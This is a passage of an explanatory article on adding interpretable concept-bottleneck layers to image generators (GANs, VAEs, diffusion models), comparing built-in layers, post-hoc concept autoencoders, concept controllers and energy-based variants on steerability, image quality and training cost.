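# Adding an interpretable concept layer to image generators: effects on image quality and control

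## What a concept layer is and which image generators it is added to

A concept layer is an internal layer of an image generator whose values represent properties of the picture that people can name and judge, such as "smiling" or "black wings". Many papers call it a concept bottleneck because the generator's information must pass through it to reach the image. Developers choose a list of properties, the named concepts, and train the layer so that its values match what the finished image shows. A person can then read the values before the image is generated or overwrite one of them, which is called an intervention.

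Partway through generating a face, a generator's concept layer might hold the value 0.9 for "smiling", which means that the face will very probably smile. A user can change the 0.9 to 0.1 and let the generator finish. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the face then stops smiling, whether everything else stays the same, including the hair and background, and whether the image looks as good as one from a generator without a concept layer. The paper covers three families of image generator, and the results depend partly on how each family turns noise into a picture.

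### From noise to image

All three families start from random numbers. The latent is the internal list or grid of numbers from which a generator produces its image. The concept layer is always between the latent and the pixels.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network called the generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image in a single pass. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image came from the training photographs rather than from G. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) describes training as a game over one score, E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where x is a real photograph and E stands for an average. Training adjusts D to raise the score and G to lower it, and afterwards only G is used. In a plain GAN, Ismail and colleagues feed the concept layer's output into the generator as its input.

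StyleGAN, a later design described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), adds an eight-layer mapping network that turns z into a second list, w. Each list holds 512 numbers, according to the review *Face editing with GAN* (2022). An 18-layer synthesis network then uses w to build the image, starting from a 4×4 grid and ending at 1024×1024 pixels. Ismail and colleagues found that the concept layer works best directly after the mapping network, where every layer of the synthesis network receives the concept layer's output.

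A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses a training image into a latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the latent. More precisely, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over latents, which training pulls towards the standard normal distribution. The VAE can therefore generate new images without the encoder, by running the decoder on a latent drawn from that standard distribution. In a VAE, the concept layer becomes the first layer of the decoder.

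Diffusion models generate an image over many passes. Training adds random noise to a photograph, step by step, until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced the version usually called DDPM, in which the network predicts the noise in the current picture and the sampling procedure uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner picture for the next step (*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs*, 2021). The noise levels run from 0, a clean image, to 999, complete noise. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers that range in 50 denoising steps to save time.

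The denoising network is typically a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the picture to a small grid, its second half enlarges the grid again, and a middle block connects the two halves where the grid is smallest. Ismail and colleagues insert the concept layer just after the middle block, so it runs at many denoising steps for each image. At the earliest steps, its input is almost entirely noise.

### The classifiers behind the idea

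Concept layers come from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of concepts from a picture and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g maps the picture x to k concept values and f maps those values to a class. Converting an ordinary classifier only requires resizing a layer to k units and adding a training penalty for every unit that disagrees with its concept label.

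*CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the approach to attribute-based classifiers of 2009. Networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate than those early systems, which gave concepts a reputation for reducing accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that the loss can be small. Their best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent of bird photographs, against 17.5 per cent for a standard network. On grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. That error fell to about 0.3 when the experimenters corrected two of the model's ten predicted concepts, which included bone spurs and narrowed joint space, using values that radiologists had recorded.

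A single number per concept is a tight channel, however, and accuracy suffers when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the channel by giving each concept a vector. For every input the network computes two vectors per concept, w⁺ for "present" and w⁻ for "absent", and from the pair it estimates the probability p that the concept is present. The layer then passes on the mixture

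w = p·w⁺ + (1 − p)·w⁻

Ismail and colleagues adopted this design for generators. For the smiling face, the user's intervention changes the layer's output from 0.9w⁺ + 0.1w⁻ to 0.1w⁺ + 0.9w⁻, while the vectors w⁺ and w⁻ stay the same.

The network computes w⁺ separately for each input, so the vector can describe a particular smile on a particular face, an advantage over a single number. This flexibility is also a weakness, because nothing in the formula restricts w⁺ to information about smiles. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that a unit that predicts a concept may also encode other information, a problem known as leakage.

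### Why eight concepts cannot specify a face

A classifier can work with a short list of concepts because its output contains little information. Identifying one bird species out of 200 takes fewer than eight bits, and Koh and colleagues used 112 yes/no attributes for this task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built one of their tests by taking eight yes/no attributes of celebrity photographs and treating each combination as a class. This gives 2⁸ = 256 classes, each fully determined by the eight attributes.

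A short list of concepts does not fully determine an image. Ismail and colleagues use eight yes/no concepts for FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits, so on average more than 270 photographs share each possible combination. A generator that received only the combination would have no basis for producing one of them rather than another. Even a thumbnail of 64×64 pixels has 12,288 colour values to fill in. A longer list narrows the possibilities but still leaves details open. Forty yes/no attributes allow about a trillion combinations, but even combined with the other attributes, "wavy hair" does not specify where each lock falls.

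Because the layer holds eight probabilities rather than yes/no answers, it could in principle encode far more than eight bits. But the extra information would be in digits that no label describes, and a person reading "smiling 0.8731" would learn nothing from the last three.

A fixed set of named concepts cannot capture everything, so Ismail and colleagues add an unsupervised embedding to the layer, a further vector that carries whatever those concepts leave out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for its unlabelled channel. Koh and colleagues had already identified a drawback of such channels in classifiers. The extra channel may also carry information about a named concept, so editing that concept may not have its full effect on the output. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this in classifiers with extra unlabelled units, which were accurate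 but whose answers changed little when their concepts were corrected.

An image generator needs the second route, whereas a classifier can do without it if its list of concepts is good enough. This is the main reason why results on concept bottleneck classifiers can't be assumed to hold for generators without new evidence, and that evidence is recent. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), which applies the method to molecules, credits Ismail and colleagues with first extending it to generation. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge a closely related method, the GlanceNets of Marconato and colleagues, which put a concept bottleneck into a VAE in 2022.

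### How a layer differs from a prompt, a class label and a probe

Most people who steer an image generator today use a text prompt, which records what the user asked for but not what the generator will produce. *DreamReader* (2026) notes that minimal changes to a prompt can give dramatically different images, while the mechanisms responsible remain poorly understood. Ismail and colleagues use the example of an "empty cup", which text-to-image models often draw with something in it. The user can reword the prompt but can't inspect it to find the cause. A concept layer with a value for "empty" gives the user a place to look, although its list of concepts is fixed in advance, whereas users can ask for anything in a prompt.

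Class conditioning comes closer to a concept layer. A conditional GAN receives a label, such as "smiling", alongside the random list and learns to produce images that fit it. The concept is again only an input. The generator never estimates from its own latent whether the face will smile, so there is no estimate, such as 0.9, to inspect or correct. Ismail and colleagues reasonably use conditional generators as baselines in their control experiments, since both these generators and those with a concept layer let a user request a concept by name.

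A probe, unlike a concept layer, is a small separate model trained to predict a concept from the activations of a finished network. The network's output does not pass through the probe, so overwriting the probe's value does not change the picture. Probes may also predict concepts less accurately. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured a concept error of about 9 per cent for linear probes on a standard network and about 3 per cent for their bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses a concept, because the activations can contain information that does not affect the output.

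The distinction between a probe and a concept layer is not always sharp. Koh and colleagues argued that even when a probe succeeds, it is unclear how to edit the activations so that only one concept changes. Kulkarni and colleagues have since built a "concept controller", which reads concepts from a generator's latent much as a probe does, then searches for a small change to the latent that alters the reading. The generated images change accordingly. Kulkarni and colleagues still do not call the resulting generator interpretable by design, because image generation does not pass through the concepts, and they class the controller as a steering tool.

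### The test images and the three demands

Nearly all the evidence comes from a handful of image collections.

| Dataset | Images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Celebrity faces, mostly used at 64×64 pixels | 40 yes/no attributes, often cut to 8 |
| CelebA-HQ | Higher-quality celebrity faces, used at 256×256 | 8 |
| FFHQ | 70,000 faces at 1024×1024 | 8 |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | 312 attributes, cut to 10 for generators |
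| Color-MNIST | Handwritten digits in colour | Ten digits and two colours |

The shorter lists contain the most balanced concepts, meaning those present in closest to half of the images. For CelebA, the eight that Kulkarni and colleagues use cover expression (a smile, an open mouth), cosmetics (lipstick, heavy makeup), features (wavy hair, high cheekbones) and whether the person is "male" or "attractive". Their CelebA-HQ list replaces wavy hair with arched eyebrows. The bird concepts include "black bill color", "solid belly pattern" and "small size (5 to 9 inches)". The eight face concepts are a fairly narrow test of a generator. Some overlap, since a person with heavy makeup usually wears lipstick too, and "attractive" is a matter of taste.

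People should be able to read a concept layer and use it to steer the generator, and adding it should not make the images worse. Kulkarni and colleagues train their layer with a separate objective for each of these requirements. Readability is usually measured by concept accuracy, which is how often the layer's reading of a concept agrees with a classifier's or a person's judgment of the image. Steerability is usually measured by taking images that lack a concept and finding the share in which a classifier detects it after an intervention. For image quality, the usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

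A model that meets one demand may not meet another. When Koh and colleagues replaced the second half of their x-ray classifier with a simpler, linear one, the concept readings stayed about as accurate, but correcting the concepts helped less, for reasons they could not explain. The three measures together also don't cover everything the user of the face generator wanted to know. Kulkarni and colleagues concede that intervening on "smiling" may also change the hair colour, and the result would still count as a success on steerability.

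## Training a generator with the concept layer built in

Most research on concept layers in image generators starts from the design that Ismail and colleagues published in 2024. Some later researchers use the layer for other purposes. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, use it to find the smallest change to a photograph that would reverse a model's prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adds it to a language model, with a new concept module that steers a whole protein sequence while the model still generates token by token. Kulkarni and colleagues depart from the design because it requires developers to train the generator from scratch, which is expensive.

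### From activation to image

The concept layer sits between two networks in the generator. These networks differ between GANs, VAEs and diffusion models, but the concept layer is the same in all of them. Its input is the activation h, the list of numbers that the first network outputs.

For each named concept, the layer follows the concept embedding design. From h it computes the "present" vector w⁺ and the "absent" vector w⁻, each m numbers long, predicts the probability c and outputs the mixture

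w = c·w⁺ + (1 − c)·w⁻

After doing this for all k concepts, the layer joins the k mixtures end to end and appends the unsupervised embedding, which also has m numbers. Its output therefore has m(k + 1) numbers. With eight concepts and m = 16, that is 144, with 128 for the named concepts and 16 for the unsupervised embedding.

Suppose that the only named concept is "smiling" and that m = 2. For one particular h, the layer computes w⁺ = (4, 1), w⁻ = (0, 3) and c = 0.2, so the face will probably not smile. The mixture is

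0.2·(4, 1) + 0.8·(0, 3) = (0.8, 2.6)

If the unsupervised embedding is (2, 1), the rest of the generator receives (0.8, 2.6, 2, 1). A user who wants a smile changes c to 0.9, and the mixture becomes

0.9·(4, 1) + 0.1·(0, 3) = (3.6, 1.2)

The rest of the generator now receives (3.6, 1.2, 2, 1). The last two numbers are unchanged, so any information they contain about the hair or the background is still there.

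The weighting also affects what each vector learns. When c is close to 1, the later layers receive almost only w⁺, so almost all of the training signal from the image goes to w⁺. When c is close to 0, almost all of the signal goes to w⁻.

An intervention can still give the later layers a combination that they rarely received in training. In the example, the network computed w⁺ from the activation of a face that was unlikely to smile, and w⁺ made up only a fifth of the original mixture. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepared their classifiers for such corrections with a training step called RandInt. It randomly replaces the predicted probability with the true label, independently for each concept, so that the later layers are also trained on corrected values. Ismail and colleagues describe no such step for generators, but it would be an obvious thing to try, because steering a generator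 consists entirely of replacing predicted probabilities with chosen values.

*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* provides some indirect evidence on whether the paired vectors help. It keeps the joint training but uses a plain multilayer network for the concepts instead of vector pairs. Its concepts are chemical substructures, such as a ring of four atoms. With ten substructures, switching one on succeeded in 32.0 per cent of attempts, against 16.1 per cent for a VAE that receives the concepts as an extra input. With 35 substructures chosen to be less correlated, it succeeded in 13.5 per cent of attempts, against 15.1 per cent for the VAE. The researchers suspect that leakage through the plain network caused the weak result, and they plan to try vector pairs next. The cause could equally be the rest of their model, which they also intend to replace.

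### The three losses

Ismail and colleagues train all parts of the generator together to minimise one total:

L = L_task + α·L_concept + β·L_orthogonality

The constants α and β weight the second and third terms. The task loss, L_task, is the usual training objective for the type of generator and is meant to make the images realistic. In a VAE, for example, it rewards accurate reconstruction of the training image.

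The concept loss trains each probability c to indicate whether the image has the concept it is named after. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln c when the training image has the concept and −ln(1 − c) when it does not. If the photograph shows a smile and the layer outputs c = 0.2 for that concept, the loss is 1.61. At c = 0.9, it would be 0.11.

The concept loss is difficult to apply to GANs because the labels describe photographs, while a GAN's generator starts from random numbers, which have no labels. Ismail and colleagues therefore add an encoder during training, as in a VAE. The generator then starts from the encoder's latent for a labelled photograph, and the concept loss compares the layer's probabilities with the photograph's labels. The task loss combines the usual adversarial loss with the VAE term that keeps the encoder's latents close to a standard normal distribution.

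The GAN loss printed in the paper has no term that compares the generated face with the original photograph, and the discriminator is only used to classify whether the face looks real. The formula therefore does not directly penalise a generator whose layer gives a high value for "smiling" when the generated face is solemn. A VAE has a more direct check, because a solemn reconstruction of a smiling photograph increases its task loss.

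The orthogonality loss is meant to stop the unsupervised embedding from duplicating the named concepts, which would weaken interventions. The loss is the absolute cosine similarity between the unsupervised embedding and each concept's mixture, averaged over the concepts. Cosine similarity is 0 when two vectors are at a right angle and 1 when they point the same way. In the example, before the intervention, the concept's mixture (0.8, 2.6) and the unsupervised embedding (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.69, so training would push them toward a right angle. An unsupervised embedding of (2.6, −0.8) would bring the loss to zero.

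The orthogonality loss discourages one form of duplication, but two vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. The vector (5.2, −1.6) is twice as long as (2.6, −0.8) and points in the same direction, so the loss is zero for both. A generator could use the longer vector for smiling faces and the shorter one for the rest without penalty.

The 2023 workshop version by Ismail and colleagues had a third additional term, a concept sensitivity loss, which the 2024 paper omits.

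### What the two extra losses contribute

Ismail and colleagues removed the losses one at a time from a GAN and measured steerability. Steerability was 25.6 per cent with all three losses, 19.9 per cent without the orthogonality loss and 11.0 per cent without the concept loss. Removing the unsupervised embedding also lowered steerability.

The 11.0% figure is a baseline. Without the concept loss, nothing ties a position in the layer to "smiling" or any other concept, so setting it to a high value disturbs the latent arbitrarily. Such disturbances apparently make a classifier detect the intended concept about one time in nine. The labels add 14.6 percentage points to this baseline. This gain also shows that the GAN forms some link between the layer's values and the finished image, although its printed loss does not enforce one.

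The orthogonality loss has a smaller effect, adding 5.7 points. Ismail and colleagues report this test only for a GAN, and the balance between the losses could well differ in VAEs or diffusion models. Even the complete GAN failed in about three out of four interventions.

### Where the layer sits

The concept layer comes at the start of a VAE's decoder and of a plain GAN's generator so that everything the later layers take from the latent passes through either a named concept or the unsupervised embedding. If the concept layer came later, the layers before it would process the latent in ways that no label describes.

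In StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, the layer again sits after the mapping network, so the concept vectors reach both the coarsest and finest grids. Generating a smile requires both, because a smile changes the shape of the mouth on the coarse grids and the creases around the eyes on the fine ones. Ismail and colleagues trained this version on faces and birds at low resolution and on FFHQ portraits at 1024×1024 pixels, and report that image quality hardly changed. They add that the same position would work in StyleGAN3, which has a different synthesis network.

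Diffusion models cannot be split this cleanly, because the second half of the U-Net also receives features directly from the first half, as the formulas in Oueslati et al. show.

### Concepts that are not yes or no

Many concepts, such as hair colour, have more than two possible values. For these, the layer computes one vector per category and a set of probabilities that add up to 1, then outputs the sum of the vectors weighted by these probabilities. The result still has m numbers, so a concept with ten categories takes up no more of the output than a yes/no concept.

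Ismail and colleagues found that such concepts work better when training forces the probabilities towards a single category. One way to do this is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose the layer gives 0.5 for black hair, 0.3 for brown and 0.2 for blond. A temperature of one quarter raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. These sharper values are closer to the labels, since each labelled photograph has only one hair colour.

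A continuous property, such as age, gets a single vector. Developers first rescale the property to run from 0 to 1, then use the squared difference between prediction and label instead of the cross-entropy. Intervening on the property is harder because there is no second vector to mix in. The user can choose a new number, but the later layers need a vector, so the model requires an additional encoder to convert the number. The datasets in the paper's experiments have only yes/no and category labels, so the continuous version remains a proposal.

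### GlanceNets, an earlier design for VAEs

Two years earlier, *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) divided the latent of a VAE into two groups of numbers. The first group represents the named concepts, and a linear classifier predicts the image's class from these alone. The second group, called opaque factors, helps only to reconstruct the image, much like the unsupervised embedding. As in the later design, training adds a cross-entropy term for the concept labels to the usual VAE objective.

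Marconato and colleagues, however, aimed to build a classifier whose concepts people could trust, and they measured its accuracy, its leakage, and how well its concepts matched the true properties of the images. They did not test how good the decoded images looked or whether changing a concept changed the image as intended.

GlanceNets also assume that the named concepts vary independently of one another. Ismail and colleagues require only that the named concepts, as a group, be separate from the unsupervised embedding. This suits their face data better because makeup and lipstick tend to occur together.

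They also suggest that the methods behind GlanceNets could fix the leakage in their own layer. The GlanceNets experiments give some reason to doubt this. In one of them, Marconato and colleagues trained models only on handwritten 4s and 5s, with one concept for each digit. They then tested whether the two concept values could be used to tell odd from even among the other eight digits, which should not be possible. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored about 28 and a GlanceNet about 2.

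The GlanceNet achieved this by rejecting about 85 per cent of the test images as unlike its training data, and the experimenters gave each rejected image a random answer. When they switched the rejection step off, leakage rose to around 30. The step that accounted for most of the reduction in leakage therefore has no clear counterpart in a generator that draws its own latents from the standard distribution, because such a generator receives no image to reject.

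GlanceNets also need labels. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), the same three researchers describe the number of labels required as moderate but not trivial, and call it one of the method's main drawbacks.

### Labels and retraining

The built-in layer needs a training set with concept labels. Fully labeling the 70,000 portraits of FFHQ for eight concepts requires 560,000 labels. Ismail and colleagues concede that labeling can be laborious, although in one of their tests labels for about a fifth of the images were enough.

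The other drawback is computing time. The largest model in the paper is a diffusion model that produces 256×256-pixel images and has 155 concepts, covering artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters. The team trained it first on a filtered part of LAION Aesthetics, a collection of captioned images from the web, and then on 15,500 selected samples. The two stages together took 240 hours on V100 graphics processors, equivalent to ten days on a single one. That is feasible for a research group, but a larger generator would need more time because the training covers the whole model, not just the layer.

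Developers also have to choose all the concepts before training starts. A ninth face concept would add m numbers to the layer's output, and the next part of the generator has no weights for them. Adding it later means labelling the images for that concept and training the model further. Someone who already has a good generator still has to train a new one from scratch, because the procedure doesn't use the existing generator's weights.

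## Adding the layer to a generator that is already trained

Kulkarni and colleagues freeze an already trained generator, split it in two and train a small network, the concept-bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE), to go between the two parts. Training requires no photographs, because the frozen generator supplies the images and a second model labels them. They tried the method on four kinds of generator, including a plain GAN, StyleGAN2 and DDPM, at resolutions from 64×64 to 512×512 pixels.

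The saving on labels is smaller than it appears. In most of the experiments, the second model was a classifier trained on labelled photographs, chosen to keep the comparison with Ismail and colleagues fair. Other runs used 128 labelled photographs, or used none and took their labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, such as the name of a concept.

### A detour through the concepts

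The first part of the frozen generator, g₁, turns random noise z into a latent w, and the second part, g₂, turns w into the image x. In a small convolutional GAN, g₁ could be the first two layers. The CB-AE adds a detour at the cut. Its encoder E compresses w into a concept vector c, and its decoder D expands c into w′, an approximate copy of w, from which g₂ produces the image x′:

z → g₁ → w → E → c → D → w′ → g₂ → x′

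E and D have about four layers each, and training changes nothing else.

The concept vector holds two scores for each yes/no concept, such as one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". A concept with several categories, such as hair colour, has one score per category. These scores are logits, which can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The vector also contains an unsupervised embedding of 40 numbers.

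With eight yes/no concepts, c has 56 numbers, 16 for the named concepts and 40 for the unsupervised embedding, far fewer than the 512 in a StyleGAN latent. In the built-in layer with m = 16, the named concepts account for 128 of 144 numbers. The CB-AE represents a smile with two numbers instead of a whole vector, so most of the detail about the smile's shape has to pass through the unsupervised embedding.

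Because g₂ is frozen, it cannot adapt to the added layer. It was trained to generate images from w but now receives w′, so any detail that the 56 numbers don't capture is missing from the image.

### The three objectives

At each training step, the frozen generator turns newly sampled noise into a latent w and an image x. The CB-AE trains on this pair with three objectives.

The first objective, which is meant to preserve the generator's output, is the sum of two mean squared errors, one between the latents w and w′ and one between the images x and x′. The second error complements the first because a small difference between latents may be invisible in the image or may distort the whole face, and only comparing the images shows which.

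The second objective makes the concept vector readable. The labelling model M assigns x a pseudo-label for each concept, and a cross-entropy loss penalises E when its logits disagree with these labels. E receives only the latent, so it learns to predict the labels M will assign to the image g₂ generates from that latent. The pseudo-labels describe x, but the user of the finished system receives x′, so E's predictions fit the user's image only if the reconstruction preserves the concepts.

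These two objectives do not train the decoder to respond to edits to c. An autoencoder could satisfy both by rebuilding the latent from the unsupervised embedding and ignoring the logits, so editing them would have no effect. The third objective therefore simulates interventions during training. The training procedure picks a concept at random, changes its logits, decodes the edited vector and uses g₂ to generate an image from the result. M then labels the new image, and a cross-entropy loss compares these labels with the old pseudo-labels after the chosen concept has been changed to its new value. The edited latent also goes back through E, and a second cross-entropy loss compares E's output with the new value.

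This objective evaluates the finished image directly, unlike the loss printed for the built-in GAN. The gradient from M's output on that image passes back through the frozen g₂ to the decoder and encoder.

The target labels also discourage side effects. If the decoder adds lipstick whenever it adds a smile, the image no longer matches the lipstick label and the loss rises. The loss covers only the named concepts, so it does not penalise a change in hair colour if hair colour is not one of them.

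The rehearsal also partly serves the same purpose as the orthogonality loss in the built-in design. An intervention does not change the unsupervised embedding, so if that embedding still encodes a solemn face, it may weaken the requested smile and again raise the loss. This is arguably a better test than measuring angles, because the rehearsal penalises any duplication that spoils the edit, whatever its geometry.

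The intervention losses update both E and D. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a later design that puts a CB-AE beside a network for finding unlabelled features. This design applies its steering loss only to the decoder, on the grounds that only the decoder has to turn an edited concept into a suitable latent. It also alternates between its objectives, with a separate optimiser for each, which avoids choosing loss weights.

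### Swapping two logits

Suppose the encoder gives a face the logits 2.0 for "smiling" and −0.2 for "not smiling". The softmax turns these into a probability of 0.90 that the face smiles. If heavy makeup has the logits 0.5 and 1.5, the concept vector begins

(2.0, −0.2, 0.5, 1.5, …)

To remove the smile, the user swaps the first two numbers:

(−0.2, 2.0, 0.5, 1.5, …)

The probability of a smile falls to 0.10, while the makeup logits and the 40 numbers of the unsupervised embedding stay the same. D decodes the new vector and g₂ generates the face. For a concept with several categories, the user swaps the desired category's logit with the highest logit. If the logits are 3.1 for black hair, 1.2 for brown and 0.4 for blond, choosing blond changes the logit for black to 0.4 and the logit for blond to 3.1.

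Kulkarni and colleagues chose swapping because the user doesn't have to guess how large a logit should be. Swapping also keeps the edited values in the range the encoder normally produces, so the decoder rarely receives an extreme value.

The strength of the edit then depends on how confident the encoder was. With logits of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of a smile is 0.55, and swapping them lowers it only to 0.45. The decoder receives almost the same vector as before, so a face with a faint smile may hardly change. A swap also offers no intermediate settings. A user could enter other values, but they might fall outside the range the decoder was trained on.

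### Which losses and which position work best

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the CB-AE with five combinations of these losses, using pseudo-labels from the supervised classifier, and compared the FID, which measures distance from real images. The complete set gave 9.52. The other four combinations gave 11.27, 12.72, 15.18 and 18.57, so the worst roughly doubled the distance. None of the combinations that dropped part of the training produced better images, even though a decoder that only had to copy the latent would seem to have an easier job. At least in this test, the losses that make the layer readable and steerable did not reduce image quality.

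Moving the CB-AE from near the generator's output to near the middle raised steerability from 27.1 to 47.3 per cent. A likely reason is that the latent near the output already resembles the picture. A smile there consists of many local details that the decoder must change consistently, and g₂ has few layers left to correct any mismatch. Near the middle, g₂ still has to generate most of the picture, so it can add the creases and shadows that go with a new expression.

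Ismail and colleagues placed their layer early so that unlabelled layers would not come before it. In a frozen generator, however, g₁ has already processed the noise in ways that no concept describes, wherever the developer splits the generator. The CB-AE does not change this, and only the path from w onwards goes through the concept vector.

### Changing the latent directly

Decoding an edited concept vector is one way to steer the frozen generator. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried leaving the decoder out and searching for a small change to the latent itself. The search looks for a list of numbers δ such that the encoder reads the desired concepts c* from w + δ:

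w* = w + argmax [−L(E(w + δ), c*)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

L is the cross-entropy between the concepts the encoder predicts and the desired concepts, so maximising −L brings the two as close as the bound allows. The experiments use a bound of ε = 0.1 and 50 steps. An entry of the latent that starts at 0.73 can therefore end between 0.63 and 0.83.

The search begins with a small random change to the latent. At each step it computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each entry would bring the reading closer to c*. It then moves each entry by a fixed amount in that direction and clips any change that exceeds the bound. The gradient runs only through the small encoder, so g₂ generates the image just once, at the end.

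Because g₂ works from w* rather than a decoded copy, the image has no reconstruction error. The bound on δ keeps the new latent close to the old one, which should help preserve the rest of the face. Kulkarni and colleagues found that, on average, this method produced more successful interventions and better images than swapping logits.

The technique comes from adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to a photograph makes a classifier give the wrong answer although a person sees no difference. The search could fail in the same way here, by finding a δ that changes the encoder's output but not the face. The experiments therefore check the result with separate classifiers that were not used in the search. These detected the desired concept in about half of the interventions, so the search often does change the picture. In some of the failures, it may well have changed only the encoder's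 output.

### The concept controller

The decoder is unnecessary if a user steers only by searching for δ, so Kulkarni and colleagues removed it and called what remained the concept controller (CC). The controller is a single network that predicts concepts from w. It is trained only on the second objective, agreement with the pseudo-labels, without the reconstruction losses or the rehearsed interventions. Another group had independently proposed a similar method for classifiers.

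Because the controller has no decoder, unedited images are identical to the original generator's output. The controller's concept predictions were also slightly more accurate than the CB-AE's, at 87.7 per cent against 86.6, perhaps because its network does not have to keep the information needed for reconstruction.

The drawback is that, unlike in a CB-AE, the image does not depend on the predicted concepts. A controller could predict every concept in a face incorrectly and the image would be the same.

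### Training time

Kulkarni and colleagues give the training time in hours on a V100 graphics processor.

| Method | StyleGAN2 | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in layer | 50 | 240 |
| CB-AE | 14 | 29.5 |
| Concept controller | 6 | 8.3 |

For StyleGAN2, the CB-AE takes a little over a quarter as long to train as the built-in layer, and the controller takes about an eighth as long. However, the hours for the built-in layer include training the generator, while the other two rows start from a generator that is already trained. A developer without one would have to add the time needed to train it, which would remove much of the advantage.

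The DDPM column is a weaker comparison. Its 240 hours match the figure for Ismail and colleagues' diffusion model, which was trained on web data and has 155 concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues used faces and birds, with at most 40 concepts. Part of the eightfold difference between the built-in layer and the CB-AE may therefore come from the data rather than the method.

Freezing the generator is more useful when the list of concepts changes. With a CB-AE or a controller, the developer retrains only that small network and can keep several versions, each with a different list, for the same generator.

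### Adding and subtracting energies

Kim, Jang and colleagues object that the CB-AE still depends on an unsupervised embedding and on a decoder whose workings nobody can inspect. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, replaced both with energy functions. An energy function assigns a number to each latent, and the lower the number, the more probable the latent:

p(w) = exp(−energy(w)) / Z

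The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is impractical to compute. The method doesn't need it, because it uses only the gradient of the energy, which Z doesn't affect.

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), an earlier paper on classification, trained networks to output energies, which score how well an image fits a concept, how well it fits a class, and how well the concepts and the class fit each other. CoCo-Bot applies energies to the latents of a frozen StyleGAN2, between the mapping network and the synthesis network.

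For each concept, a network takes the latent and the concept's value and produces logits. A softmax turns the logits into a reading, as in the CB-AE, and LogSumExp turns them into the concept's energy by summing their exponentials and taking the logarithm. For example, logits of 2.0 and −0.2 give a reading of 0.90 and an energy of ln(e^2.0 + e^−0.2), or about 2.1. Swapping the logits would leave the energy unchanged, so the formula alone does not distinguish a smiling face from a solemn one. That information has to come from the concept value the network receives as input.

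The total energy of a latent is the sum of its eight concept energies. To train the networks, Kim and colleagues borrow the noise schedule of diffusion models. They take a latent w₀ from the mapping network and mix it with random noise n:

w_t = √α_t · w₀ + √(1 − α_t) · n

The factor α_t shrinks as the noise level t rises. A score-matching loss trains the gradient of the total energy to point from noisy latents back towards clean ones, and a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.001 fits the readings to pseudo-labels.

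Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the system computes the gradient of the total energy and moves the latent slightly in the direction that lowers the energy. The frozen synthesis network then turns the final latent into an image. Older energy-based models sample with long random walks, which are slow and often unstable in high-dimensional spaces. The noise schedule is meant to avoid both problems.

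A user intervenes by changing the weights in the sum. A concept that should appear gets the weight 1, and a concept that should be absent gets −0.001. For a smiling face with makeup that is not male, the energy becomes

1 · e(smiling) + 1 · e(makeup) − 0.001 · e(male)

No further training is necessary, because the energies add. However, the negative term has only a thousandth of the positive term's weight, so it hardly moves the latent. Negating a concept this way is closer to leaving it out of the sum than to steering away from it.

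The signs in the July 2025 version's formulas also appear inconsistent. If low energy means high probability, probability rises along the negative gradient of the energy, but the score-matching loss fits the gradient without the minus sign. This is probably a typo in the paper rather than an error in the code, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would have to resolve it first.

The method has since been renamed twice. *EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added experiments on birds to those on faces. The third version, *CoBELa* (2025), keeps the main parts of the design: a frozen generator, one energy function per concept, addition to combine concepts, subtraction to negate them, and sampling along a noise schedule. It also extends the criticism of earlier work to "opaque concept embeddings", a description that fits the vector pairs of Ismail and colleagues.

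In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 75.7 per cent on CelebA-HQ, compared with 74.4 per cent for the autoencoder of Kulkarni and colleagues, with almost the same image quality. They also claim that users can combine several concepts without unwanted changes, but in that version they support this with example pictures and give no success rate. Their claim that everything passes through named concepts also needs qualifying, because each image still starts from unlabelled random noise.

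### Built-in layer and controller on the same molecules

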